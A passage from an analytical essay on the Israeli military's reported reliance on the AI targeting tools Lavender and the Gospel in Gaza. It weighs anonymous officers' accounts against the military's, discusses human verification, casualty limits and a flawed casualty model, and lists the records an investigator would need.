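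The examination by an analyst that the military describes could also catch such mistakes, as long as it included finding out who had the phone. The military says analysts look at the sources behind a suggestion and, where relevant, at additional information. But it also says both tools work from intelligence that analysts have already gathered and categorised, and six officers told the Times that the databases sometimes held outdated information. An analyst who checked a suggestion against the same outdated entry would confirm the mistake, as the reviewers did before the bombing of the embassy in Belgrade.

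Schmitt objected in his Lieber Institute analysis that critics had taken the 20 seconds out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one step among several. This is a fair objection to the number alone. In B.'s account, however, the only step left after checking that the target was male was to assess collateral damage, which concerned the neighbours and not whether the man was a fighter. If that account is right, no later step made up for the short review.

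The military may also have had enough people to do more. Spending half an hour on each of the roughly 430 targets it attacked each day would have taken 27 people working eight-hour days. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock early in the war. Not all of them could judge Arabic intercepts, and reviewers would have had to examine extra names to replace the ones they rejected. But the Post reported that the intelligence corps had cut its Arabic specialists in the years before the war to make room for engineers, so any shortage was partly the army's own choice.

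In the first days of the war, Israeli leaders feared an invasion from Lebanon, and soldiers were still fighting Hamas inside Israel. That could excuse hurried strikes on rocket crews and on fighters about to cross the border, but it is a weaker reason for hurrying a strike on a low-ranking man asleep at home. Five officers told the Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a set number of targets each day, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more. If these accounts are accurate, much of the time pressure came from superiors rather than the enemy.

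On the casualty estimate, the military says it uses all reasonably available information for each strike. That does not answer the criticism of the phone model, and the military did not address the Times's questions about it. From November 2023, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was producing badly wrong estimates. In November and December, Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, little or nothing happened for at least several weeks. Anyone who received those warnings and kept using the model without checking its estimates has a much weaker excuse than an officer who used it in October.

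Staff also had few strike results from which to learn. In earlier wars, intelligence officers checked after a strike whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. +972 Magazine's sources said that the army dropped this check for junior militants marked by AI. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets told the Times that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed. The military says that it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data, but it has not explained how it would correct the data after a mistaken killing if nobody established who had died.

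### What follows on each view

Hardly anybody defends the use of AI in Gaza as its critics describe it. The permissive view allows a commander to rely on a system that seldom errs, when other intelligence supports its output and the decision is urgent. In the critics' account, the system reportedly erred in one case in ten, officers did not look for supporting intelligence, and the decision was often not urgent because the target was asleep. Schmitt and Mimran both defend the systems, but they assume that people verify the output.

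In his defence, B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief probably does distort judgement, and an unmeasured human process might have been less than 90 per cent accurate. But the army could have used the software and then checked the phone. A source also said that "statistically it's fine", but the duty is to verify each man.

If the military's account is accurate, most of the reliance on Lavender and the Gospel would be acceptable under the permissive view, because commanders acted on an analyst's conclusion rather than a score, but it would not yet be acceptable under the stricter view, because the military has published no evidence of how many mistakes its analysts catch.

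On the third view, much depends on how officers used the limit of 20. Kingsley and colleagues describe the order as only capping what an officer could approve, so an officer could still have refused a strike expected to kill more than one civilian for a junior militant. The military's rule against approving strikes by category requires this kind of judgement. But +972 Magazine's sources said that officers applied the limit to all junior militants without weighing individual cases. One of them, A., said that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist". If so, the officers skipped the judgement that this view treats as essential, and better software would not have corrected that.

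The size of the limit also makes it harder to believe that officers weighed each case. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped lead the campaign against Islamic State, said the casualty cut-off value for a low-level commander was typically zero. American practice does not define the law, and Gaza in October 2023 was a different war. Still, few lawyers could easily explain how killing one ordinary fighter could regularly justify 20 civilian deaths.

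Some conclusions do not depend on which version is true. A listing in Lavender was not enough to justify attacking anyone, since the military's own rules prohibit attacks on that basis alone. The reported faults in the casualty model also remain even if analysts verified every name correctly, because an army can identify a fighter and still misjudge who is in his house. The evidence for those faults comes mainly from anonymous soldiers, but there are many of them, two outlets found them separately, and the military has not specifically denied what they said about the model.

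Responsibility for bad identifications depends on disputed facts. If a few units ignored the procedure, the fault lies first with their analysts and the superiors who should have noticed. If senior officers approved the use of Lavender's list without verification, as +972 Magazine reported, the analysts were following instructions, and the main responsibility lies with those officers.

### Why the death toll does not settle it

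More than 15,000 Palestinians died in the first two months of the war, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. These figures do not prove that officers trusted AI too much.

In one hypothetical strike, officers correctly identify a junior militant, correctly expect 15 civilian deaths, and bomb his house. In another, they bomb the house of a civilian who once bought a militant's phone, killing him and 14 relatives. Both strikes kill 15 civilians, but only the second raises the question of whether officers relied too much on a target recommendation. The software made no mistake in the first, where the legal question is whether anyone could reasonably accept 15 civilian deaths for that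 target.

Omand similarly argued that if things were going wrong in Gaza, it was because people had "the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. He may have separated the rules from the machines too sharply, since software that finds thousands of junior militants makes a permissive rule far more deadly. But the dates support part of his argument. The high command raised the limit to 20 on the first afternoon of the war, about two weeks before the army reportedly allowed officers to adopt Lavender's list automatically, so that approval cannot explain the deaths in between.

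Other factors also made the strikes deadly. According to the Times, bombs of 1,000 or 2,000 pounds made up 90 per cent of the munitions Israel dropped in the first two weeks, and warning shots on roofs became rare. Hamas built tunnels under homes and put fighters among civilians, as +972 Magazine's own sources accepted. Hamas's conduct does not release Israel from its duties, but it would have made many strikes deadly even with perfect information.

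The death toll is still evidence if somebody compares it with the forecasts. If an army expected 100 deaths from 50 strikes and nearby hospitals report 600, a reasonable commander would stop trusting the estimates and find out why the numbers differ. She has notice that something is wrong, even before anybody knows whether the fault lies in the software, the data or the bombs.

### The records that would settle it

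Most of the disputed facts should have left a trace in Israeli files. An investigator with access would want six kinds of record.

- The test of several hundred names, with the threshold in use, the definition of a correct answer and the evidence the checkers used. This would show whether "90 per cent" meant fighters or anyone connected with Hamas.
- The history of Lavender's threshold, day by day, beside the number of names it produced and the number of people attacked.
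- The written orders on verification, including any approval to adopt the list automatically and the reported cut from two human sources to one. These would show whether reliance on Lavender alone was a policy or a breach of it.
- The log of each review, showing which sources the analyst opened, for how long, and whether the analyst rejected the name.
- The casualty estimate for each strike, with the time of the last observation, the time of the attack and any later count of the dead.
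- The warnings about the phone model, with the names of those who received them and what they did next.

The names that analysts rejected may be the most informative evidence. If Lavender was wrong about 100 of every 1,000 names and analysts rejected only five, their review cannot have removed most of the mistakes, whatever the procedure required. The military's account would be much more believable if they rejected 150, though an investigator would still have to check whether those were the right ones to reject.

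Much of this is understandably secret, since it would reveal how Israel collects intelligence. But a court or an independent panel could examine it in private and publish the rates without revealing the methods. The military told the Times in 2024 that a panel appointed by its chief of staff was investigating hundreds of strikes. By then, nobody had been charged over the air campaign, and only two officers were known to have lost their posts, both of whom had overseen a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers.
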